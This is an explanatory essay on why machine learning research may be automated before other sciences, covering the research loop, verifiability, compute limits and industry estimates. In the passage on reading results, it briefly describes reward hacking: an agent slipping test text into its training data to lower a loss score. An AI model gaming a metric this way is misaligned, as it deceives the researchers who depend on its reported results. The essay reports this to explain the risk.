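# Why Machine Learning Research May Be Easier to Automate Than Other Sciences

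## What machine learning research consists of and what automating it would mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, unlike older software, which follows rules a programmer wrote. It produced the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of what people now call "AI". Researchers look for better ways to build such systems, test these methods, and work out why some of them succeed. AI systems now do a good part of this work at the companies with the most capable models.

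Automating AI research means having AI systems do some or all of the work that human machine learning researchers and engineers would otherwise do. Many people at AI companies expect this to happen before biology, chemistry or economics is automated. If they are right, AI progress could speed up while laboratory work still limits the pace of other fields. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that dangerous capabilities could then arrive faster than anyone can measure them or test safeguards.

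### One project, from question to next step

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The training program usually feeds the model its documents in random order.

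Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more if it trained on the hardest documents last. This question starts the research loop, the cycle of choosing a question, designing an experiment, building it, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Coming up with the idea takes no money or equipment. But the researcher probably has a dozen others, and testing them all requires time on the same limited set of computers.

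Design turns the hunch into a comparison. The researcher plans two versions of one model that see the same documents and use the same amount of computing, one version in random order and the other in order of difficulty. "Difficulty" needs a definition, for instance how badly an older model predicts the document. Success needs one too. The usual measure is the loss on text that the model never saw in training:

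$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens of the unseen text, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. A model that predicts well has a low loss. The researcher may also use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand mathematics problems with known answers.

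Before trying such an idea on the company's largest model, a researcher plans a proxy experiment, a small test meant to predict how a method will behave at a much larger scale. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that comes to $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second needs about 83 hours, or 83 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs that share the load well finish in a little over ten hours. Two runs of the same recipe rarely end at the same loss, because each starts from different random numbers, so a careful researcher runs each version three times. Comparing two versions therefore takes about 500 GPU-hours.

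Next, somebody has to write a script that scores and sorts the documents, and change the program that feeds them to the model. This takes a laptop with access to the company's shared code. A few years ago, a researcher or an engineer did this work. Now it is often done by an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps, for example by writing and running code, without a person directing each step. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The worst errors at this stage produce no error message. If the sorting script drops every long document from one version, the runs will still finish, but the comparison will be worthless.

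The runs happen on a cluster, a large group of linked GPUs that many teams share and infrastructure engineers maintain. Laboratories ration their experiment compute, the computing power they spend on testing ideas rather than on training the final model or serving users, so a job may wait in a queue. Six small runs need little attention once they start. For large runs, researchers have to spread the work efficiently over many machines, watch for signs of failure, and intervene during the run using rules of thumb, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The researcher with the sorted documents might wait two days between deciding on the experiment and learning its result, a delay called the feedback time.

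Suppose the sorted version ends with a loss 0.01 lower than the shuffled one, while repeated runs of the same version differ by about 0.004. The gap looks real, but its cause is less clear. Training programs usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, so a document changes the model less if it comes late. Sorting therefore changed both the order of the documents and how strongly the model learned from each one. A researcher who notices this will want another run with adjustments of constant size. Another possible cause is that some of the "unseen" text slipped into the training documents. An agent instructed only to lower the loss may even put that text there itself. This is called reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

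Finally, the researcher decides whether to drop the idea, vary it, or repeat the test at ten times the size, and the loop starts again. An idea that works at several sizes may be used in a frontier training run, which trains a model at the largest scale of its day and occupies a very large cluster for weeks or months. For example, a cluster of 20,000 GPUs running for 90 days uses 43 million GPU-hours, about half a million times as much as one of the small runs. Senior staff decide whether to include the idea, and they can seldom do the run twice to compare the results with and without it.

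Much research is about post-training, the further training that makes a language model useful after this first, general training. Before post-training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for answers that pass some check. A researcher who wants to test a new reward goes through the same loop with different data.

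### Three meanings of "automated"

People use the word "automation" loosely. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies it to any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development, including a tool that completes lines of code. Chan and colleagues describe a range from using AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage of research. Three claims within that range matter most, and they are easy to confuse.

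1. Agents carry out experiments that people specify. The researcher writes down the two document orders, the measure and the number of runs; the agent writes the code, launches the jobs and comes back with the numbers.
2. Agents choose the experiments for a problem that people set. The researcher asks only for a better order and supplies a way to score it. The agents decide what to compare, and it falls to them to notice that the size of the adjustments has muddied the result.
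3. Agents also choose the problems. Nobody has told them that document order is worth a month of anyone's time, or that the next model should be cheaper to train when it could instead be more honest.

Anthropic describes a similar progression in its own staff's careers. A new employee gets a task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude does well at the first kind of work and increasingly at the second, but has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. In an April 2026 project, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed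 every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

Experimental taste is the skill agents need to choose and interpret experiments within a fixed problem, and problem choice is the skill of deciding which questions deserve work. The two overlap because a problem like "make the model better at mathematics" is so broad that whoever picks the experiments is also picking smaller problems. The most extreme case of automation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human involvement, and it would require all three kinds of automation at once.

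### How far it has gone by late 2026

Agents at AI companies now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, according to AISI's primer. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

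IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned a level of automation. The scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0, no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leadership to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work reached collaboration or higher, and none of it reached full autonomy. An obvious weakness is that a Claude model graded Claude's contribution. If the grader is too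 generous by a steady amount, however, that casts more doubt on the 26% figure than on the rise since February.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The journalist 龙 reports more of the company's figures in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, though those hours can include work that leads nowhere. Between January and August, the agents' output grew most in writing research and infrastructure code. Deciding what to work on, or whether to continue or stop, remained a very small share of their output. Experiments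 per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, and the company does not credit agents with the whole increase.

AI agents' success varies a great deal with the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs, but only about a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers.

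None of these figures shows whether the models are improving faster. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying that question at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that AI assistance was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot easily check it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The website Globaia's account of METR's findings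 says the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

### Five features for comparing fields

Every experimental science has some version of the research loop, but the loop differs between fields in ways that affect how much of it an AI system could take over. Most of these differences are in five features.

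1. Whether the work is digital. The document-order project happened entirely on computers. A wet lab, which works with physical samples such as cells, tissues or chemicals, needs hands or robots as well.
2. Feedback time. Two days for the sorted documents; a whole season for a field trial of a new wheat variety.
3. Cost per experiment, in money and in scarce equipment. Machine learning researchers pay mostly in GPU-hours, while other scientists pay for reagents, animals, telescope time or human volunteers.
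4. How well anyone can check a result. A task is verifiable if a procedure that needs no expert judgement can check its result cheaply and reliably. "Lower the loss on this unseen text" comes close, provided the text stays unseen. "Explain why sorting the documents helped" does not.
5. Who judges a result's importance. A lower loss does not settle whether document order deserved 500 GPU-hours in the first place. In a company the research managers may decide that, and elsewhere it may be the other specialists in a field, who can take years to make up their minds.

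## The case that machine learning is unusually easy to automate

Machine learning does well on most of these features, and people who expect AI to take over its research early build their argument on them. The argument has four premises:

1. Machine learning researchers study code and data, so an agent can reach everything they study.
2. Many of their experiments finish in minutes or hours, and an agent can run copies side by side.
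3. Results come as numbers. A number tells an agent whether it is getting anywhere, and a company can use the same number as a reward when it trains a better agent.
4. Most progress comes in small steps. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it.

Machine learning stands apart because it combines purely digital material, numerical measures of progress, and quick experiments. A historian who works from scanned archives also has purely digital material, but has no numerical score to show whether a book is improving. A fruit-fly geneticist has plenty of numerical data, but has to wait for the flies to breed and grow.

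### An agent can reach everything

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark starts from the fact that AI systems are software, and so consist of code. Models now write code well and can complete increasingly long series of coding tasks without help. Clark adds that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks like cleaning data, reading it and launching experiments. Each might take a person a few hours, and current models can work alone for longer than that.

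An agent with the right permissions could open every file in the document-order project, including the texts, the sorting script, the training program, and the log of the loss at each step. It could also read the exact value of any of the model's billion parameters at any point in training, whereas biologists have no comparable access to a mouse.

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball lists the main kinds of work at an AI company as speeding up complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the programs people use to interact with a model. Ball argues that much of this work amounts to software engineering. AI companies often treat research and engineering as one job, and OpenAI gives both groups the title "Member of the Technical Staff".

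"Reduces" may be too strong. The AI researchers in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) disagreed widely about how fast automation would come, but all focused mainly on engineering tasks such as writing and debugging code. The two most optimistic predicted that within five years agents would build and run experiments from a plain-language description, which might cover half or more of their own working time. Agents at AI companies already do this, but it is the part of the job that most resembles software. An agent can have access to every file without knowing which one matters. In the document-order project, the training program contained the clue that late documents change the model less, and a researcher with full access could still have missed it.

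### Short experiments, run side by side

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asks to what extent an AI can practise a task. To practise, the AI must be able to start afresh and make many attempts, and an automatic process must reward each attempt. Machine learning experiments meet the first two conditions about as well as anything in science. A researcher can restore the program, the data and the model to their earlier state, change one line and run everything again, whereas a doctor cannot restore a patient to their condition before treatment.

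Machine learning experiments vary widely in length. A billion-parameter training run takes ten hours on eight GPUs, but testing a new prompt may take minutes, and timing a small piece of code takes less than a second. Since separate runs do not depend on one another, a hundred of them on a hundred machines take no longer than one. Clark mentions an early use of this, neural architecture search, in which a program tried out network designs automatically.

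Volume matters because research forgives failure. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this one of its reasons for expecting early automation: what counts in science is the best idea, however many bad ones came with it. Surgery has no such tolerance. Suppose only one in twenty of an agent's ideas works, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is

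$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

A mediocre agent with a large budget can still find a good idea by trying many. But if about 57 of 60 attempts fail, the agent has to recognise the good idea among the failures, and it needs enough GPUs to run all 60. Buying another GPU cluster costs much more than copying the agent.

### Why a score matters twice

The argument relies on scores to recognise good ideas. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the fullest explanation of why scores matter. Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional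 to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

The law follows from how reinforcement learning works. Trainers do not have to know how to solve a task, as long as they have a way to check attempts and reward the good ones. Karpathy similarly argues that neural networks can automate what people know how to verify, whereas older software could automate what they knew how to specify.

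Scores also help after training, while the agent is working. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes software engineering (SWE) agents that write their own tests and then spend a very long time using them to improve their programs. These agents make plenty of poor decisions, but the tests expose most of them, so a mistake usually delays the project rather than ruining it. Redwood Research thinks this benefit is larger than the one during training. Agents do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only their trainers could check, such as a mathematics problem with a secret answer key. The key is useful in training, but an agent facing a new problem does not have one.

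According to Wei, a task is easy to train for to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

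### The conditions applied to the sorted documents

Take the document-order project again, and hand an agent the task of finding the order that gives the lowest loss on unseen text.

Comparing two losses is objective and needs no expert judgment, but someone has to choose the test text, and which model ranks higher might depend on whether that text is mostly news articles or computer code. A company ultimately wants a model that people find useful, which is related to a low loss but not the same thing.

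Speed is the condition the project most clearly fails. Scoring a finished model is quick, but the agent's solution is an order of documents, and the only way to check an order is to train a model on it. That takes ten hours, roughly ten thousand times longer than the few seconds Wei has in mind. The agent could test orders on a smaller model with less data. By the formula $6ND$, a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens require a hundredth of the computing, so a run would take about 50 minutes on one GPU, or about six minutes on eight. But the best order for a tiny model may not be the best for a large one.

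Candidate orders can in principle all be checked in parallel, but in practice this depends on the available hardware. A single run for each of 100 candidate orders uses about 8,300 GPU-hours.

Noise causes more trouble than it seems to at first. Suppose the results of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.004. Now let the agent try 100 orders, none of them any better than shuffling, and run each one once. With that many tries, the luckiest typically beats the average by about 2.5 standard deviations:

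$$2.5 \times 0.004 = 0.01$$

When a search keeps the best of many scores, chance alone can produce a gain as large as one that would look real in a comparison of only two versions. The search will therefore keep reporting improvements that do not exist unless it repeats the winning run with fresh random numbers. Repeating helps only with random error. If the test text has leaked into the training documents, every repeat will show the same false gain.

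The project fits the fifth condition best because loss is continuous. An agent can see that a half-sorted order did slightly better than a shuffled one, then try a more fully sorted one. On most benchmarks, each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many questions also gives a smooth score.

Other parts of machine learning, such as kernel design, fit the conditions far better. A kernel is a small program that tells a GPU how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. An agent that rewrites a kernel can compare its output with that of a slow version known to be correct, time both, and learn almost immediately whether the rewrite worked. Clark lists kernel design among the signs of progress, but concedes that it suits AI unusually well because its rewards are easy to check.

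Wei's own favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best ones. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. Machine learning researchers usually worry about overfitting, which means finding something that works only on the test. Wei observes that overfitting doesn't matter here, since nobody needs the answer to work on any other problem. By contrast, overfitting still matters for the document order, because a company wants an order that will work on its next, larger model, which does not exist yet.

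### Progress in small steps

Fast experiments and clear scores help much more when progress comes from small improvements than when it depends on rare flashes of insight. Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and concludes that it is mostly like building with Lego. Researchers take a system that works well, increase something such as the data or the computing power, find an engineering fix for whatever breaks, and increase it again. Much of the remaining work consists of running known experiments with different settings. Clark allows for exceptions, but ideas that important arrive years apart. Two examples are the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which saves computing by using only part of the network for each token.

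Anthropic makes the same case in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It adds that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how fast a laboratory can run experiments and how many it can run at once. Clark co-wrote that essay, so it is hardly an independent opinion. Redwood Research has no such tie, and reports a similar understanding that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with unremarkable judgement would speed it up considerably. Ball describes the work as a "grinding pursuit" of small gains, and cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that improvements in method together let a company get about four times as much out of the same computing power each year.

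These people know the field well and their accounts agree, but they are giving impressions of how progress happens. None of them counts how much progress came from each kind of idea. Clark and Anthropic both quote Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. That line describes where the effort goes, and it does not follow that 99% of the results would arrive without the inspiration. If thousands of small improvements all build on the transformer, automating such improvements would still not give a laboratory the next advance of that kind.

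Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, each person could steer far more research than before, because people would spend most of their time on that small fraction of the work while Claude did the rest. It also suggests that judgement may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. Anthropic considers the possibility that more computing power and data will not give models the judgement of a great researcher, but thinks it unlikely that progress will stall.

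More workers might not bring proportionally more progress. Ball imagines a company with ten times as many researchers, most of them AI. If the gains grow in proportion, which Ball considers unlikely, the yearly improvement rises from four-fold to 40-fold. If the human researchers were already finding most of what there was to find, it might rise only to 4.8-fold.

Clark estimates a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. His estimate for 2027 is 30%, because he thinks AI research needs more than small steps. It also needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, which models had not yet shown in a major way when he wrote in May. He expects an early demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two, since frontier models cost far more and draw on the work of many people. If nothing of the kind has happened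 by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental flaw that only human invention can fix.

By October 2026 Clark sounded more confident. His *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) says that AI has begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously, and that the world is in the "early stages of the singularity". The singularity means technological change too fast for people to follow or predict.

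Redwood Research puts the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about half Clark's figure. It raised its estimate from about 15% after seeing how well agents handled huge software tasks that are easy to check, though it calls its estimates unstable. Its estimate seems to be lower than Clark's partly because it thinks most AI research is hard to check or depends on good judgement.

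### First in line

Machine learning research could also be automated first because AI companies decide what their models learn to do, and they want help with their own research before anyone else's. They employ people who can tell a good experiment from a bad one, and they can train models on years of code changes and other records of how their researchers work. On this view, other work done on a computer may be about as easy to automate, but AI companies will get to it later.

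*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* combines both explanations. Two of its reasons concern the nature of the work. AI research tolerates trial and error, and it may reward raw intelligence more than most jobs do. The other reasons concern the position of the companies. AI researchers earn a great deal, so replacing them makes sense even while automated workers are scarce and expensive to run. Few rules require a human to do the job. The companies may also make their own predictions come true, because they can choose where to direct their efforts. Clark reports that investors have put $500 million into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to automate AI research.

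Ege Erdil doubts that AI research is much easier to automate than remote work in general, all of which he expects AI to take about 20 years to automate. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argues that real workplaces are messy, and that a picture of research as writing code and reasoning about results leaves out most of the mess. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett add that most of a researcher's tasks require abilities such as acting independently, handling images as well as text, and keeping track of a long project. They argue that an AI with enough of these abilities to replace a researcher entirely could replace most other workers too.

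The two explanations lead to different expectations about other work done on computers.

| Kind of work | If machine learning is easier by nature | If it is merely first in line |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with computer-checked proofs | Automated early, even with modest investment, because checking is cheap | Automated when AI companies decide to work on it |
| Economics based on existing data | Slow even with heavy investment, because no score settles most disputes | Catches up once companies acquire the data and the experts |
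| Machine learning questions without a score, such as why a method works | Lags well behind the rest of machine learning | Advances with the rest, since the companies, staff and records are the same |

The third row is especially useful because it compares two kinds of work within the same companies. Experience in other fields, which a later section compares, is harder to interpret because each of the two causes strengthens the other. Companies invest in tasks they can score, and that investment produces more ways to score them. Wei stresses that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for example by writing thorough test cases before anyone attempts a solution. Machine learning has so many benchmarks partly because its researchers spent years building them. Economists with the same money and patience could build more checks than they have now, though probably not for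 every question they care about.

### How much of the field each premise covers

The premise about code and data comes closest to covering all of machine learning. It applies to studying why a model lies as much as to writing a faster kernel, but it has exceptions. Training robots may require new recordings of people doing physical work, which, as Ball notes, an AI researcher on a server cannot collect. Ball also points out that a researcher with a promising idea has to persuade colleagues and managers to give it computing time, which is much harder to automate than programming.

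Clear scores are available for much less of the research. Redwood Research looks for tasks in AI research that take few resources to check and need no new ideas. The tasks it finds are writing a fast version of an experiment whose design is already precise, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a benchmark that takes few resources to run. It is unsure about collecting data and about building environments for reinforcement learning, since it is hard to tell a sound environment from a flawed one. Most research at AI companies doesn't meet both criteria, because checking it requires a resource-intensive experiment or because someone needs good judgement to think of the idea, set up the test or interpret the result.

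Some subjects within machine learning may also be easier to automate than others. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* discusses the risk that making models more capable will prove much easier to automate than making them safe. Researchers cannot safely try out a safety method on an AI far more intelligent than people, so they cannot directly check that it works. Safety research may also depend more on new concepts. Both kinds of research consist of code and data, so the difference in how easily they can be automated comes from the argument's other premises.

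A small step can still be hard to check, though this is easy to miss because so many small steps consist of raising a number. Redwood Research gives the example of letting the machines in a large training run wait for each other less often. This modest engineering change makes the run faster, but it may also make the model slightly worse, and finding out takes an expensive experiment.

The premise about quick experiments has a similar limit, which matters most for Clark's account of progress. In that account, researchers learn what to fix by making a system larger and seeing what breaks. Some faults appear only at the new size, so a ten-minute test on a small model will not reveal them. An agent can repeat such tests by the thousand, but a laboratory cannot always use them to decide what to do next.

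## The case that experiments remain slow and expensive

Critics of the argument for early automation can accept that agents write good code and still object that machine learning is an empirical science. Neither people nor agents could have worked out by reasoning alone whether training on the hardest documents last would lower the loss. Someone had to train the models and compare them. Training requires GPUs, which limit machine learning research as bench space limits a chemistry laboratory. If a lab added many agents but no GPUs, most of the agents would soon be waiting to run experiments.

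The shortage may also get worse. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more experiments. Agents may help a company use its GPUs more efficiently, but once they have removed the waste, progress slows unless the company buys more hardware. Agents could then do all the work of human researchers and still speed up AI progress only modestly.

Company budgets are consistent with experiments being expensive. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of the models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, generating text to train other models,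 and other research. These figures measure money, and experiments get less computing per dollar than final runs because GPUs sit idle between runs and while someone debugs a failed job. Agents might reduce that idle time.

### Total compute, waiting time and competition for chips

A "compute bottleneck" can mean any of three limits. The most obvious is total compute, the number of GPU-hours a company can use to test ideas in a month. Total compute can grow quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But that growth depends on investors, chip factories and power stations. Anthropic concedes that chip production or grid expansion might hold back AI progress more than any lack of intelligence.

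Another limit is the time a single run takes. A company can shorten a run by spreading it over more GPUs, but only up to a point, because the GPUs have to keep exchanging results. If ten two-day experiments each depend on the result of the one before, they take twenty days, no matter how many agents are available. According to Epoch AI, the training time of frontier language models has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020.

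The third limit is that experiments compete with other uses for the same chips. A company also needs GPUs to serve its customers, train its next frontier model, and run the agents themselves. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run coding models inside the company grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so the absolute increase may have been smaller than "100-fold" suggests, but a GPU running an agent cannot run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI also says that demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity to serve them.

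### What 720,000 GPU-hours can buy

Suppose a research team has 1,000 GPUs for 30 days:

$$1{,}000 \times 24 \times 30 = 720{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

The table shows three ways to use them. The model sizes assume the same GPU speed as the document-order project and the same 20 training tokens per parameter. A careful comparison again takes six runs.

| Cost of one experiment | Experiments in the month | Careful comparisons | Largest model each could train |
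|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GPU-hours | 18,000 | 3,000 | 700 million parameters |
| 3,000 GPU-hours | 240 | 40 | 6 billion parameters |
| 720,000 GPU-hours | 1 | none | 93 billion parameters |

Experiments of 40 GPU-hours suit questions with many possible answers and effects that show up in small models, because the team can try thousands of answers that turn out to be wrong. Examples are which of 500 rules for filtering web pages gives the lowest loss, and how fast to lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

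With 3,000 GPU-hours, the team can test whether a gain from the small tests survives in a model almost ten times the size, or whether a new network design still trains stably. Some methods only work on models that are capable enough. A researcher interviewed by Forethought gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. It worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The team can make 40 careful comparisons of this kind, so most of its ideas will go untested at this scale.

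A team can use its whole budget on one run to test the complete recipe, for example to see whether twenty changes that each helped separately still help together, or whether some fault appears only after weeks on a thousand machines. The team then has one result and nothing to compare it with. Even this run uses only a sixtieth of the 43 million GPU-hours in the frontier training run described earlier.

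Adding agents does not increase the number of experiments the cluster can run. If it can run 18,000 small experiments, a hundred agents could run 180 each, and ten thousand agents fewer than two each. If the agents run on the same cluster and occupy a fifth of it, the total falls to 14,400.

The waiting time does not change either. A small experiment takes five hours on eight GPUs. The cluster can run 125 of these at once, but an agent that needs each result before it plans the next experiment can run at most 144 in a row in 30 days. An experiment of 3,000 GPU-hours takes 30 hours on 100 GPUs, which leaves time for 24 in a row over the same period.

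### What researchers expected to slow them down

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies how much such limits would matter. The researchers imagined that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, while its computing power grew at the usual rate. The copies would run on extra hardware, so they would not compete with experiments for computing power.

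Most of the five researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for GPUs. Forethought summarises their estimates of overall progress as 2 to 20 times faster than normal, but the most cautious researcher expected three years of progress in two years, which is only 1.5 times faster. The most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three years.

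The estimates for single projects show what the researchers disagreed about. Let $w$ be the share of a project's time that extra thinking cannot shorten, mostly waiting for runs. If thinking becomes 900 times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/900}$$

One researcher thought a past project would have gone 50% faster, which implies that $w$ is about two thirds. Another thought a project would have gone ten times faster, which implies that $w$ is about a tenth. In both cases, nearly all the remaining time would be spent waiting.

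The five also differed over how much good judgement could reduce the wait for results. Their estimates of the gain from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher thought competent people already choose experiments about as well as the noise in the results allows. Others expected large savings from avoiding bugs, particularly if those include experiments that run perfectly but answer the wrong question. They expected small experiments to gain most, because writing the code takes longer than running it. One interviewee pointed out that fine-tuning, a short round of further training on specialised data, uses so little computing that a shortage of talent holds it back more than a shortage of GPUs. Another expected the company to use many of its agents to earn money for more chips.

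The sample is only five people, all from Forethought's own professional contacts, and they spoke in March 2024, before agents could do much research. Their numbers are guesses about a hypothetical company. Forethought thinks the five best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Such researchers have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles, so the fact that most of them named this obstacle carries some weight.

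In Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, described earlier, three of the eight participants raised computing power as a practical obstacle, even once AI is capable enough (Owen, 2024, *Automation of AI R&D*). They were mainly concerned about competition for chips. If agents need a lot of computing power, a company might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models.

### Getting more out of each GPU-hour

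Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers limited compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without new hardware. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argues that the objection is weaker than it looks, because there are several ways abundant thinking could help researchers learn more from the same number of GPU-hours.

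Agents could choose and design experiments better. If a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, as one interviewee suspected, the team could learn more from 240 well-chosen experiments than from 2,400 carelessly chosen ones. A later section covers how much agents have improved at choosing experiments.

They could also run smaller experiments. A team that cuts each test from 3,000 GPU-hours to 300 can run 2,400 tests a month. This helps only if the smaller tests still predict what happens in large models, which is disputed.

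More efficient code helps even when that condition isn't met. If agents rewrite the training program to run twice as fast, the same cluster completes 36,000 small experiments.

Finally, agents could watch every run and stop the failures early. Suppose 80% of ideas fail, and an agent can recognise a failure after a fifth of the run. The average cost of an experiment falls to

$$(0.2 \times 40) + (0.8 \times 0.2 \times 40) = 14.4 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

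The team can then run 50,000 small experiments, or 100,000 with the faster code. But early stopping works badly for some ideas. In the document-order project, the sorted version puts the hardest documents last, so any benefit might appear only in the last hours. An agent that stopped runs with a poor start would probably have ended that run before then. Early stopping can also save only so much, because even if failed runs used no compute, the successful fifth would still have to run to the end.

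The objection assumes that an essential input stays fixed while the agents multiply. Davidson's most ambitious reply is that this input, the number of experiments, grows as research progresses. When researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

A sceptic can answer that researchers mostly learn from experiments close in size to the largest models, for example a hundredth the size of a frontier run. More efficient training does not allow more of these experiments, because the frontier model uses the same improvements. Davidson responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions. He adds that frontier runs have grown much faster than the world's computing power, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, yet progress in algorithms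 has not slowed.

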